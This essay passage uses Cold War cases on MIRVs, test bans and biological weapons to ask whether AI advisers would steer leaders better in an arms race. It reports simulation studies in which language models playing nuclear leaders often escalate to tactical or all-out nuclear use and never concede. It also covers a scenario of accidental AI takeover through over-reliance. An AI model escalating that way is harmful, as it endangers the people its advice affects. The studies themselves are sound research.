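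Johnson had approved MIRV development in 1965, partly as insurance against Soviet missile defenses. McNamara and the State Department soon opposed the program because they expected the Soviets to copy it. In January 1968 McNamara pointed out that accurate MIRVs on the Soviet SS-9, a very large ICBM, could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos. The United States first tested MIRVs that August. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, might have supported a ban, but they kept quiet to avoid a fight with the military. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that month prevented the talks in which they could have proposed one.

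At a June 1969 meeting of the National Security Council, Nixon asked why the United States shouldn't stop testing MIRVs for a year, according to minutes published by the State Department. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that the Americans weren't yet satisfied with their own weapon, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. Nixon then asked whether MIRV mattered because it could hit more targets, and Wheeler replied, "Targets." Johnson had approved MIRV largely to get through Soviet defenses, but it now had a second justification that would remain even if those defenses were limited.

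Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that in ten years MIRVs would leave both countries worse off, because the Soviets had bigger missiles that could carry more warheads. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on each SS-9. Four hundred of those missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, more than three for every Minuteman silo. Smith wanted both sides to stop where they were. He warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

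He had little time, because the United States had flown seven MIRV tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. Satellites or radar could probably detect flight tests, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. A test ban therefore had to come before testing ended, much as a ban on thermonuclear tests would have had to come before the first hydrogen bomb.

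The opponents of a ban had serious arguments. The Joint Chiefs said a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protection of a treaty. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that the Soviets could deploy MIRVs secretly but the Americans could not. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told the June meeting that clouds continuously covered more than half the areas his analysts needed to search, though he thought the analysts could probably give timely warning of cheating large enough to matter. Kissinger saw MIRV as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 missiles the Soviets were adding each year.

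In July, Smith answered Kissinger's argument by proposing that the two sides suspend MIRV tests if the Soviets agreed to start no more ICBMs or submarine missiles (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*). Nixon did not let him offer this to Moscow. The president had already dismissed the idea of stopping in place as "a gimmick," and when the talks began in Helsinki, he gave his delegation no authority to bring up MIRVs. The Soviets didn't bring them up either. Smith thought they might have expected Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject.

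### The Senate vote and an offer made to fail

Others kept giving Nixon the same warning. In March 1970, Spiers told a senior State Department official in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defense would serve American security best. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, and Kissinger's science advisers thought American intelligence could safely monitor such bans without inspections inside the Soviet Union.

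In April the Senate considered Resolution 211, which proposed that both countries stop testing and deploying new strategic weapons. Two Republicans, John Cooper and Edward Brooke, had written it, and the Congressional Record (1970) shows the Democratic leadership backing it and promising to support Nixon if he proposed a freeze. The Senate passed it by 72 votes to 6, but the vote did not bind Nixon.

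Nixon's delegation then proposed a MIRV ban that he and Kissinger expected the Soviets to reject. It required inspections on Soviet territory and prohibited testing and deployment, but not production. The Americans had nearly finished testing, so they could have kept making warheads, while the Soviets could never have tested theirs. The Soviets replied with a plan that suited them just as well, which banned production and deployment but not testing, and required no inspections. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the American offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

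McCloy wrote angrily to Nixon in June that the American proposal was unreasonable and would almost guarantee another round of competition. He also doubted that anyone could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it was separated from the rest of the package. He was right, because the Americans finished testing that summer and the Soviets would no longer consider a ban on flight tests alone.

In this case, good advice clearly reached President Nixon, and he rejected it. It is much less clear whether the Soviets would have accepted a ban. They were behind in the technology and would have had to trust the Americans not to use what they had already learned. Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation who later became secretary of defense, concluded that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up." But Nixon could have made a serious offer to see how the Soviets would respond, and he chose not to.

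### The Soviets catch up

The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the 1,710 American missiles permitted by the Interim Agreement would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviets. The same month, Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviets also deployed MIRVs.

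The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. Some American intelligence projections were as high as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, although at 500 a year the Soviets would have added only 5,000 in a decade.

Laird, the secretary of defense, told the June 1969 meeting that if Soviet tests had all succeeded, Moscow had "moved ahead of us." His worry looks mistaken, because the Soviets had been testing missiles with several warheads but did not test true MIRVs for another four years. The Americans had also overestimated Soviet bomber and missile programs in the 1950s. Better intelligence would have weakened one argument against a pause, but it would also have shown Nixon how large a lead he would be giving up.

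By the spring of 1973 Kissinger wanted the limits he had helped to prevent. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, warned Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs "eventually could place us in a disadvantageous position." He set out three main options:

- Freeze all MIRVs. The Americans would stop at 350 Minuteman missiles and 416 Poseidon submarine missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviets would have none.
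- Ban MIRVs only on the heaviest ICBMs, which the United States did not plan to build.
- Freeze MIRVs on all ICBMs. The Americans would keep their 350 Minutemen, and both sides could put MIRVs on submarines.

Nixon approved the last of these, but Brezhnev flatly rejected it, and Kissinger later admitted privately that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him. In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford provisionally agreed that each side could have 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, far more than the Americans had in 1973.

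Kissinger told reporters on December 3, 1974, that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970." In 1979 he told senators that if the two countries could have avoided developing MIRVs, "we would both be better off," which answered almost exactly the question Smith had asked ten years earlier.

Kissinger seems to have understood the danger in outline but given too much weight to a lead that would last only a few years. In July 1970 he had sent Nixon a memorandum explaining how Soviet MIRVs would one day threaten American ICBMs, and two members of his staff had supported Smith's proposal. Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, finds Kissinger's later explanations "a bit disingenuous." If Kissinger's account is right, a better adviser might have helped by making him think the matter through. Even if he already understood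 the danger, an adviser could have helped by pressing him on how soon the lead would end, though Smith and McCloy had tried something close to that.

### What scientists could and could not detect

Scientific advisers had more direct influence on decisions about nuclear testing, because the main question was technical. At the end of March 1958, after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. According to the National Security Archive, the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to have scientists work out whether each side could detect the other's tests.

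Eisenhower's scientists had already told him that a halt to testing would suit the United States. They thought the Americans were ahead in weapons design and would keep a technical lead for several years if both sides stopped after the next American test series. Eisenhower could therefore follow the advice to hold back without giving up an advantage, which was not true of Smith's advice on MIRV.

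The experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes one Western team, with members from four countries, facing four delegations from the Soviet Union and its allies. The experts concluded that a network of monitoring posts could supervise a ban. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) called this finding more important because the Soviet experts agreed with it. He offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. The negotiations opened on October 31, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing within days.

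An underground explosion may release none of the debris that revealed the first Soviet test in 1949. It shakes the ground, so monitors have to distinguish it from an earthquake, and more earthquakes resemble a small explosion than a large one.

Just before the moratorium, the Americans had exploded several bombs underground in Nevada, and the measurements showed that such tests would be harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. Eisenhower's science advisers publicly announced this finding in January 1959. Other scientists then suggested that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. A joint American and British technical group was studying this "large hole" by September, as the documents listed in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* show.

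The scientists had helped to start the negotiations by saying that states could verify a ban, but their later findings from Nevada made a complete ban harder to obtain. A less honest adviser who favored the ban might have played down those findings. The Soviets suspected that the Americans were inventing new reasons to send inspectors into the Soviet Union.

The voluntary halt lasted almost three years. American military leaders disliked extending it, and the Soviets ended it in September 1961 by starting a huge series of tests. Negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would require. By early 1963 the Soviets would accept two or three a year, while the Americans wanted seven, so that summer they left underground tests out of the agreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under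 water, where each country could detect them with its own instruments.

The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout, and both superpowers kept to it apart from some radioactive leaks from underground tests. It did much less to slow weapons development, because designers kept testing new warheads underground, including some for MIRVs. The treaty had diverted the arms race into a permitted channel, a phrase Smith used six years later.

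### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969, the same month he kept his negotiators from discussing MIRVs, Nixon gave up all biological weapons without asking the Soviets for anything in return. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. On November 25, Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defenses such as vaccines.

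Advisers did a lot to bring this about. That spring Laird, who by then opposed a MIRV ban, had asked the National Security Council for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, and Kissinger recommended it to Nixon. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes both the request and the recommendation. The government had not reviewed the whole subject in more than 15 years. On November 10, officials from several departments completed a long report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), and the Council discussed it about a week later.

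Outside experts also took part, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger and had long argued against the weapons. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes a paper that circulated privately in September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons. In early 1970 Nixon extended his decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

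Nixon said that biological weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. These are military reasons as well as moral ones, because a general can't rely on a weapon that may take days to work, depends on the weather and could infect his own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. If anything, cheap germ weapons would help poorer countries that could not afford nuclear ones. Even so, the Pentagon was divided over Nixon's decision.

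The rest of Nixon's decision also suggests that military value mattered. After reading the same review, he kept chemical weapons, which his military still had some use for. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program* explains that he kept them to deter other countries from using theirs.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviets then secretly expanded their program, much of it through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the program, which studied diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military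 plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but he later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the program in 1992.

This is evidence against the hope, held by most of Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, that a rival will follow a good example. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement.

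Nixon's decision still did the United States little obvious harm. The Soviets never used the weapons against it, and a matching American stockpile would hardly have added to nuclear deterrence. In terms of the earlier games, the United States lost little by holding back while its rival raced, so Nixon didn't need much confidence in Soviet restraint. The Soviet program did endanger everyone else, though, because its laboratories could have released something much worse than anthrax.

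### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did leaders understand the danger? | Could rivals check compliance? | What was the weapon or test thought to be worth? | Did the rival agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense, 1972 | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Little against a large attack | Yes | Two small sites each |
| MIRV, 1969 to 1972 | Yes, at least in outline | Flight tests, probably; finished missiles, only with inspections | A great deal to the side ahead | Received no serious offer | Both sides built it |
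| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Mostly, but not small underground tests | Less to the side ahead | Yes, until 1961 | Almost three years without tests |
| Tests above ground and under water, 1963 | Yes | Yes, from a distance | Less once underground tests could replace them | Yes | Lasting ban |
| Underground tests, 1963 | Yes | Not reliably without inspections | A great deal to weapons designers | Not on inspections | Testing continued |
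| Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972 | Yes | No | Little to a nuclear power | Signed, then cheated | The United States stopped and the Soviets expanded |

Leaders understood the danger in every case but went ahead in two of them. The MIRV case alone shows that leaders who understand a danger don't always avoid it. But the table can't show that understanding made no difference, because it includes no leaders who were unaware of the danger. Nixon might have built MIRVs in exactly the same way without Smith and McCloy, but Eisenhower would probably have had no test ban talks to join without the Geneva experts.

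The ability to check compliance doesn't by itself explain which weapons leaders limited. Satellites or radar could probably have detected MIRV tests, yet the two sides never banned them, while Nixon gave up biological weapons that nobody could monitor. Verification mattered more when both sides wanted an agreement. In the 1963 test ban, negotiators prohibited almost exactly the tests their instruments could detect.

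The explanation that best fits the results is that leaders limited weapons and tests that seemed to offer little, or that they could replace, and kept the ones they expected to give them an advantage. This explanation can become circular if it relies on what leaders said afterwards, since a president who gives up a weapon has good reason to call it useless. For missile defense and MIRVs, some evidence predates the decisions. McNamara called a heavy defense futile five years before the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs were pressing for MIRVs by early 1967. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, because Pentagon officials disagreed about their value.

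Six rows are too few to show which factor mattered most. Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations, so several explanations will fit the same cases. The rows also aren't independent. Half involve Nixon and Kissinger, and the negotiators dealt with missile defense and MIRV together. All six involve the same two rivals, each with enough nuclear weapons to survive a mistake about a lesser one. The cases can't show how often good advice succeeds.

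The column on the rival's agreement also partly reflects what American leaders chose to ask. Eisenhower asked about testing and got an answer, and Nixon asked about missile defense and got a treaty. But Nixon's MIRV offer was designed to fail, so the Soviet refusal is weak evidence of what Moscow would have accepted in 1969.

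## Whether AI would be a better adviser than the experts of 1949

Nixon rejected Gerard Smith's warning about MIRVs, and Truman never heard the best case for a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Someone hopeful about AI could accept both accounts and reply that these advisers had human weaknesses. They had careers and rivals, they often saw only part of what the government knew, and nobody tracked how accurate their forecasts were. The nuclear record is poor evidence about AI if those weaknesses explain why good advice failed, but it is better evidence than it seems if an AI adviser would share them or have new ones that are just as bad.

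### Divided counsel

AI could have helped with some of the disagreement among Truman's advisers. The GAC's two groups never explained why they differed, and nobody put together the Commission's scattered remarks about a conditional pledge and the detection of Soviet tests. Doing both would have taken a few pages of careful writing and no secrets that the Commission lacked. An AI could have given Truman a clear account of the test ban that Bundy later wished someone had offered him.

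An AI adviser could not easily have settled the main dispute, which was whether Stalin might hold back. Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer and still disagreed with him. More staff work would have clarified their disagreement without ending it.

AI advisers could also reproduce the divisions of 1949, because each would serve its own principal's aims and a government contains many principals. The Pentagon's AI would have helped the Joint Chiefs write a stronger paper for the Super, and the State Department's might have helped Kennan finish his paper against it in time. If every department used the same model, they might agree more often, but they could also all make the same mistake. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) warns that shared suppliers could cause related failures across several ministries and allied governments. Agreement between departments could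 then hide doubts about the evidence, like those Army intelligence made visible in 1960 when it dissented from the missile estimate in a footnote.

### Careers, agencies and the price of unwelcome advice

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and wanted the most American ones. An AI has no service to protect and no promotion to lose, so it should remove some of this bias, unless its developers trained the bias in. But the developers have a large stake in advice about AI itself, because a company racing to build AI might also supply the adviser that tells a president whether the race is safe.

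Human advisers can also be punished for advice that others dislike. In November 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his long letter to Truman, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. In December the Atomic Energy Commission, which Lewis Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most of them concerned his communist friends and relatives, and a false story he had told security officers during the war. But he was also charged with opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision.

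A three-member board heard witnesses on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in April and May 1954. Vannevar Bush said people could read the board's charges as putting a man on trial for his opinions. Edward Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands other than Oppenheimer's. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and thought more enthusiasm from him might have encouraged other scientists to join the work. On June 29, a day before the clearance was due to expire, the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, who had advised Truman against the hydrogen bomb, dissented. In 2022 the Department of Energy voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

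The Commission's majority said it relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his views in 1949, so it is too simple to say that he lost his clearance for his advice. The hearing also came four years after Truman's decision, so it could not have affected the advice Truman received. If it had an effect, it was on later advisers, who could see that opposing a weapon might one day be among the charges against them.

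An AI would have no career to lose at a security hearing, but a government that disliked its advice could retrain it, replace it or tell it not to raise the subject again, and a corrigible AI would have to allow this. Oppenheimer's opponents could take away his access to secrets, but they couldn't change his mind, and Bush, Conant and Rabi all testified on his behalf. Retraining could remove an AI's objection completely unless somebody had kept the old version.

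A leader might silence an AI without meaning to. If a president tells an AI in January to stop repeating its objections and get on with the plan, the AI may not say in June that the objections have become stronger.

### Secrets and forecasts

Kennan advised Acheson without knowing how many bombs the United States had. A government could remove this weakness by letting an AI read everything. But the AI would then hold all the government's secrets in one place, and a spy might get to them, as Klaus Fuchs got to the Manhattan Project's. Security officers would probably want to divide up an AI's access much as they divide up people's.

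The AI will also have learned about strategy mainly from published writing. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that this writing leans heavily toward threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice many of their doubts only in private. Strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. Panda and Reddie offer, as a plausible guess, that this may explain why AI models escalate in simulated crises.

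Forecasting is probably where AI could improve most on the experts of 1949. The GAC gave the Super a better than even chance of being built within five years, and the Americans tested one three years later, but we can learn very little about a forecaster from one success. An AI could answer thousands of smaller questions with a probability for each, and officials could check how often it was right. They would still have the least evidence of its accuracy on the largest questions. Pozniak and Sania point out that the results of a diplomatic decision may take years to appear and are hard to trace to any single choice.

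Better forecasts might not have changed Truman's decision either. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and an honest AI would have given the same answer as his advisers. To change his mind, it would have had to show him that waiting was safe. York could show this in 1975 because he knew how the Soviet Layer Cake differed from a two-stage bomb, but in January 1950 the Americans had not worked out the two-stage design. An AI that could foresee the difference might well have been able to design the two-stage bomb, and a loyal one would have done so if Truman had asked.

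### Models in the role of leaders

Several researchers have recently put AI models into simulated conflicts, following a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve games had a deadline.

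On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more aggressive one, and it notified only the side whose action it had changed.

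At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that a simulated accident then raised. No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

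Having the same model on both sides did not guarantee peace. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while a game between two copies of Claude escalated quickly and ended in seven turns.

GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, usually after holding back while its rival escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in every one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they came with. Still, a government that had tested this model only without deadlines would have had a poor idea of how it would behave when officials believed time was short.

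The models' forecasts could also fail when accuracy mattered most. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead. Payne found that in games with deadlines, the models tended to identify the warning signs but still forecast restraint.

All this is weak evidence about advisers. A model playing a president has to act, while an adviser can lay out the choices and leave the decision to someone else. Each of Payne's games produced a winner and a loser, whereas two states in an arms race can both do fairly well by holding back. Using a weapon in a crisis is also a different decision from building one. Truman ordered work on the Super in January 1950 but never used a nuclear weapon in the Korean War, which began that June.

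How researchers set up a game may matter as much as which model plays it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players staged nuclear demonstrations in the first version, but they launched nuclear strikes only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they don't know which difference mattered. If the goal made the difference, their result supports the worry about obedience, because a loyal AI takes its goals from its leader.

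Maxim Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round the players chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The outcomes had the same ranking as in a prisoner's dilemma. He ran 80 games of each version, divided among four models:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65 percent |
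| Same, but players can send messages | 42.5 percent |
| Three players | 81.3 percent |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100 percent |

The messages were not binding, yet attacks became much less common. Almost all the attacks in the first two versions came in the opening round, before either side could have read a message. The prospect of communication therefore seems to have restrained the models more than the messages themselves did. This gives some support to the hope that communication between rivals' AIs could calm a race, although here the models made the decisions themselves.

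Governments would still need a way to check an AI's promises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two countries that sign an arms control agreement and each use their own AI to help make decisions. At present, neither country could verify that the other's AI would avoid a catastrophic escalation. Truman and Stalin did not face this problem because neither expected to depend on the other's advisers.

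### Models in the role of advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. The researchers told eight American and Chinese models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions and asked them to recommend one option from a short list. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the team turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences to the text. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

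| Decision | Scenarios | Countries advised | What the models recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | 9 with nuclear weapons | A nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 25 | 107 of all kinds | Refusal in 41 to 72 percent |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear program | 25 | 50 of all kinds | Most often a middle course |
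| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | 43 without them | Almost always no |

In the last row, all eight models advised against building the bomb at least 99 percent of the time, and three did so every time. None of these countries already had nuclear weapons, though, so no model had to answer Truman's question of whether a nuclear power should build a bigger bomb. Every prompt in this group also included the opinion of a local official. In the published example, Japan is considering a bomb and some officials object that it would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model cited the treaty, American protection, Japan's reputation for promoting peace and the risk of a regional arms race. Truman had no such treaty to break and no stronger ally to protect him, though his scientists did warn him about a race.

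The models were much less cooperative on arms control. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, advised against an agreement in 72 percent of its answers and Google's Gemini in 69 percent, while Baidu's ERNIE favored cooperation in 59 percent and GPT-5.2 in 56 percent. Every prompt again included an added opinion. In the published example, Russia must decide whether to join a ban on nuclear tests, and the added opinion is that stopping could help its rivals. The only reason offered for joining is "due to domestic pressures" from health and environmental groups, although there are stronger reasons for a test ban. The wording may therefore have made the models more cautious about building weapons but less willing to support arms control. Jensen and colleagues never asked these questions without the added opinions, so they cannot measure the effect.

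A small follow-up test suggests that the models disliked the choices they were given more than they disliked arms control. For a few of the scenarios, the test let them answer "none of the above" and propose something else. On arms control, 14 of 24 answers did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. That resembles Fermi and Rabi's idea, which nobody developed for Truman. An adviser that readily suggests a conditional agreement might have improved the debate of 1949, though 24 answers to three scenarios are limited evidence.

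The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. On arms control, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all five times for 63 percent of prompts and ERNIE for 48 percent, so an official who disliked the first answer might get one they preferred by repeating the question. Fermi and Rabi also changed their minds over a single weekend, but they had spent that weekend arguing with colleagues.

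Advice also depended on which country was asking. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike about 10 percent of the time when the United States had to decide and 31 percent of the time when North Korea did. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences can be reasonable, because states have different nuclear strategies. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Two governments could therefore get different advice from the same model, which is a problem for Goldhaber's hope that each government will know its rivals are hearing much the same advice.

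The benchmark includes no human answers, so it can't show whether people would have advised better. But *Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a simulated conflict over the Taiwan Strait in which the human players kept raising the stakes while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. NSI also had concerns about the AI's reliability.

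### Whether leaders would listen

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would not hand nuclear decisions to an AI or follow its advice against their own judgment. Elected leaders rarely lack confidence in themselves, and voters would punish one who deferred to an AI. Only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power over such decisions. But leaders who would reject an AI's advice to start a nuclear war may also reject its advice to leave an arms race, which would weaken Shulman's view.

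Leaders do sometimes give way to advisers, as Eisenhower did in 1954 when his defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed a halt to nuclear testing. Those men ran the departments he would have needed to carry out a halt, and they could have taken their case to Congress. An AI would have no department or allies in the Senate, and a loyal one wouldn't seek them. It would have to rely on being right and on the leader knowing that it usually was.

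Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worries that leaders will listen to AI too much. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he has described a future in which AI in effect takes over by accident, because people in authority, perhaps including the president, rely on it so heavily that they can no longer make decisions without it.

Researchers have little evidence for choosing between these predictions. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 papers for work on evaluating AI in foreign policy and found only 12. They recommend studying people and AI together, because testing the model alone cannot show what officials will do with its answers.

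The experiments that do involve people mostly concern smaller decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were better than a similar group from the general public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain this, though the researchers can't prove it. Most presidents have had no such training, and they have no quick way to find out whether advice about a race was correct.

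People can trust a machine too little or too much. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected its output and shot the plane down. They also cite research showing that people rely too much on automation that has been consistently accurate. A president might therefore ignore an AI's first warning about a race or, after years of accurate advice, trust it completely on a question unlike any it had answered before.

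Senior officers seem to trust AI more for strategic decisions when people keep some control over it, its purpose is not lethal and there is international oversight. Lushenko (2026) found this in an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room*. The officers gave opinions about imagined systems, and none had to act on advice they disliked.

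A leader who keeps the final decision can still depend on an AI to present his options, as Truman depended on Acheson's draft in January 1950. If an AI had written that draft, it might have warned Acheson against cutting the paragraph that postponed the decision on production, but it would still have cut the paragraph when he asked.

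## How an AI race differs from a nuclear one

Only a few governments could build a hydrogen bomb and nobody could sell one, whereas companies build AI for paying customers. Aircraft could also collect debris from a bomb test without entering the country that ran it, but training an AI model releases no debris to collect. Truman's decision may therefore be a poor guide to what leaders would do in an AI race, even if their AI advisers were much like his human ones.

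### What scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz finds that researchers take three things from the nuclear record: concepts such as deterrence, warnings about policies that would fail, and precedents for radical plans. Many of the warnings concern proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Critics say that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and that software changes faster than uranium and is harder to track. Most scholars in Hatz's review see a risk of arms races in military AI, but they avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI has so many civilian uses.

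Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz includes, compare the successful treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons with the American plan of 1946, which failed. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

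### The plan for international control

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal proposed a way to keep any single government from having the bomb. Its experts, led by Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use, while countries kept their peaceful reactors. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain much if the system collapsed.

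Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, largely because Congress found him acceptable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and changed its plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with a plan of his own.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
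|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Surrender at a later stage | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for violators | Swift, with atomic attack possible | Up to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | None on atomic matters | Still in force |

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium supplies. Baruch wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. The United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up almost nothing. The Soviet plan favored the Soviets just as heavily, and historians believe Moscow offered it mainly as propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained,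 which in effect vetoed it.

Officials in Washington made mistakes that a good adviser might have corrected. Baruch fought hard over the veto, although critics pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the Security Council's rules. Many officials also expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years. As late as 1948, General Groves described the contest between Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation."

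But Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to a rival that already had the bomb. Inspecting AI would raise a similar problem, because a close look inside a data center could reveal military work or help a spy copy the model.

### Companies and their customers

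Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Private companies lead in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. So two leaders with excellent advice could sign a treaty and still fail to stop the race unless each could control the companies in their own country.

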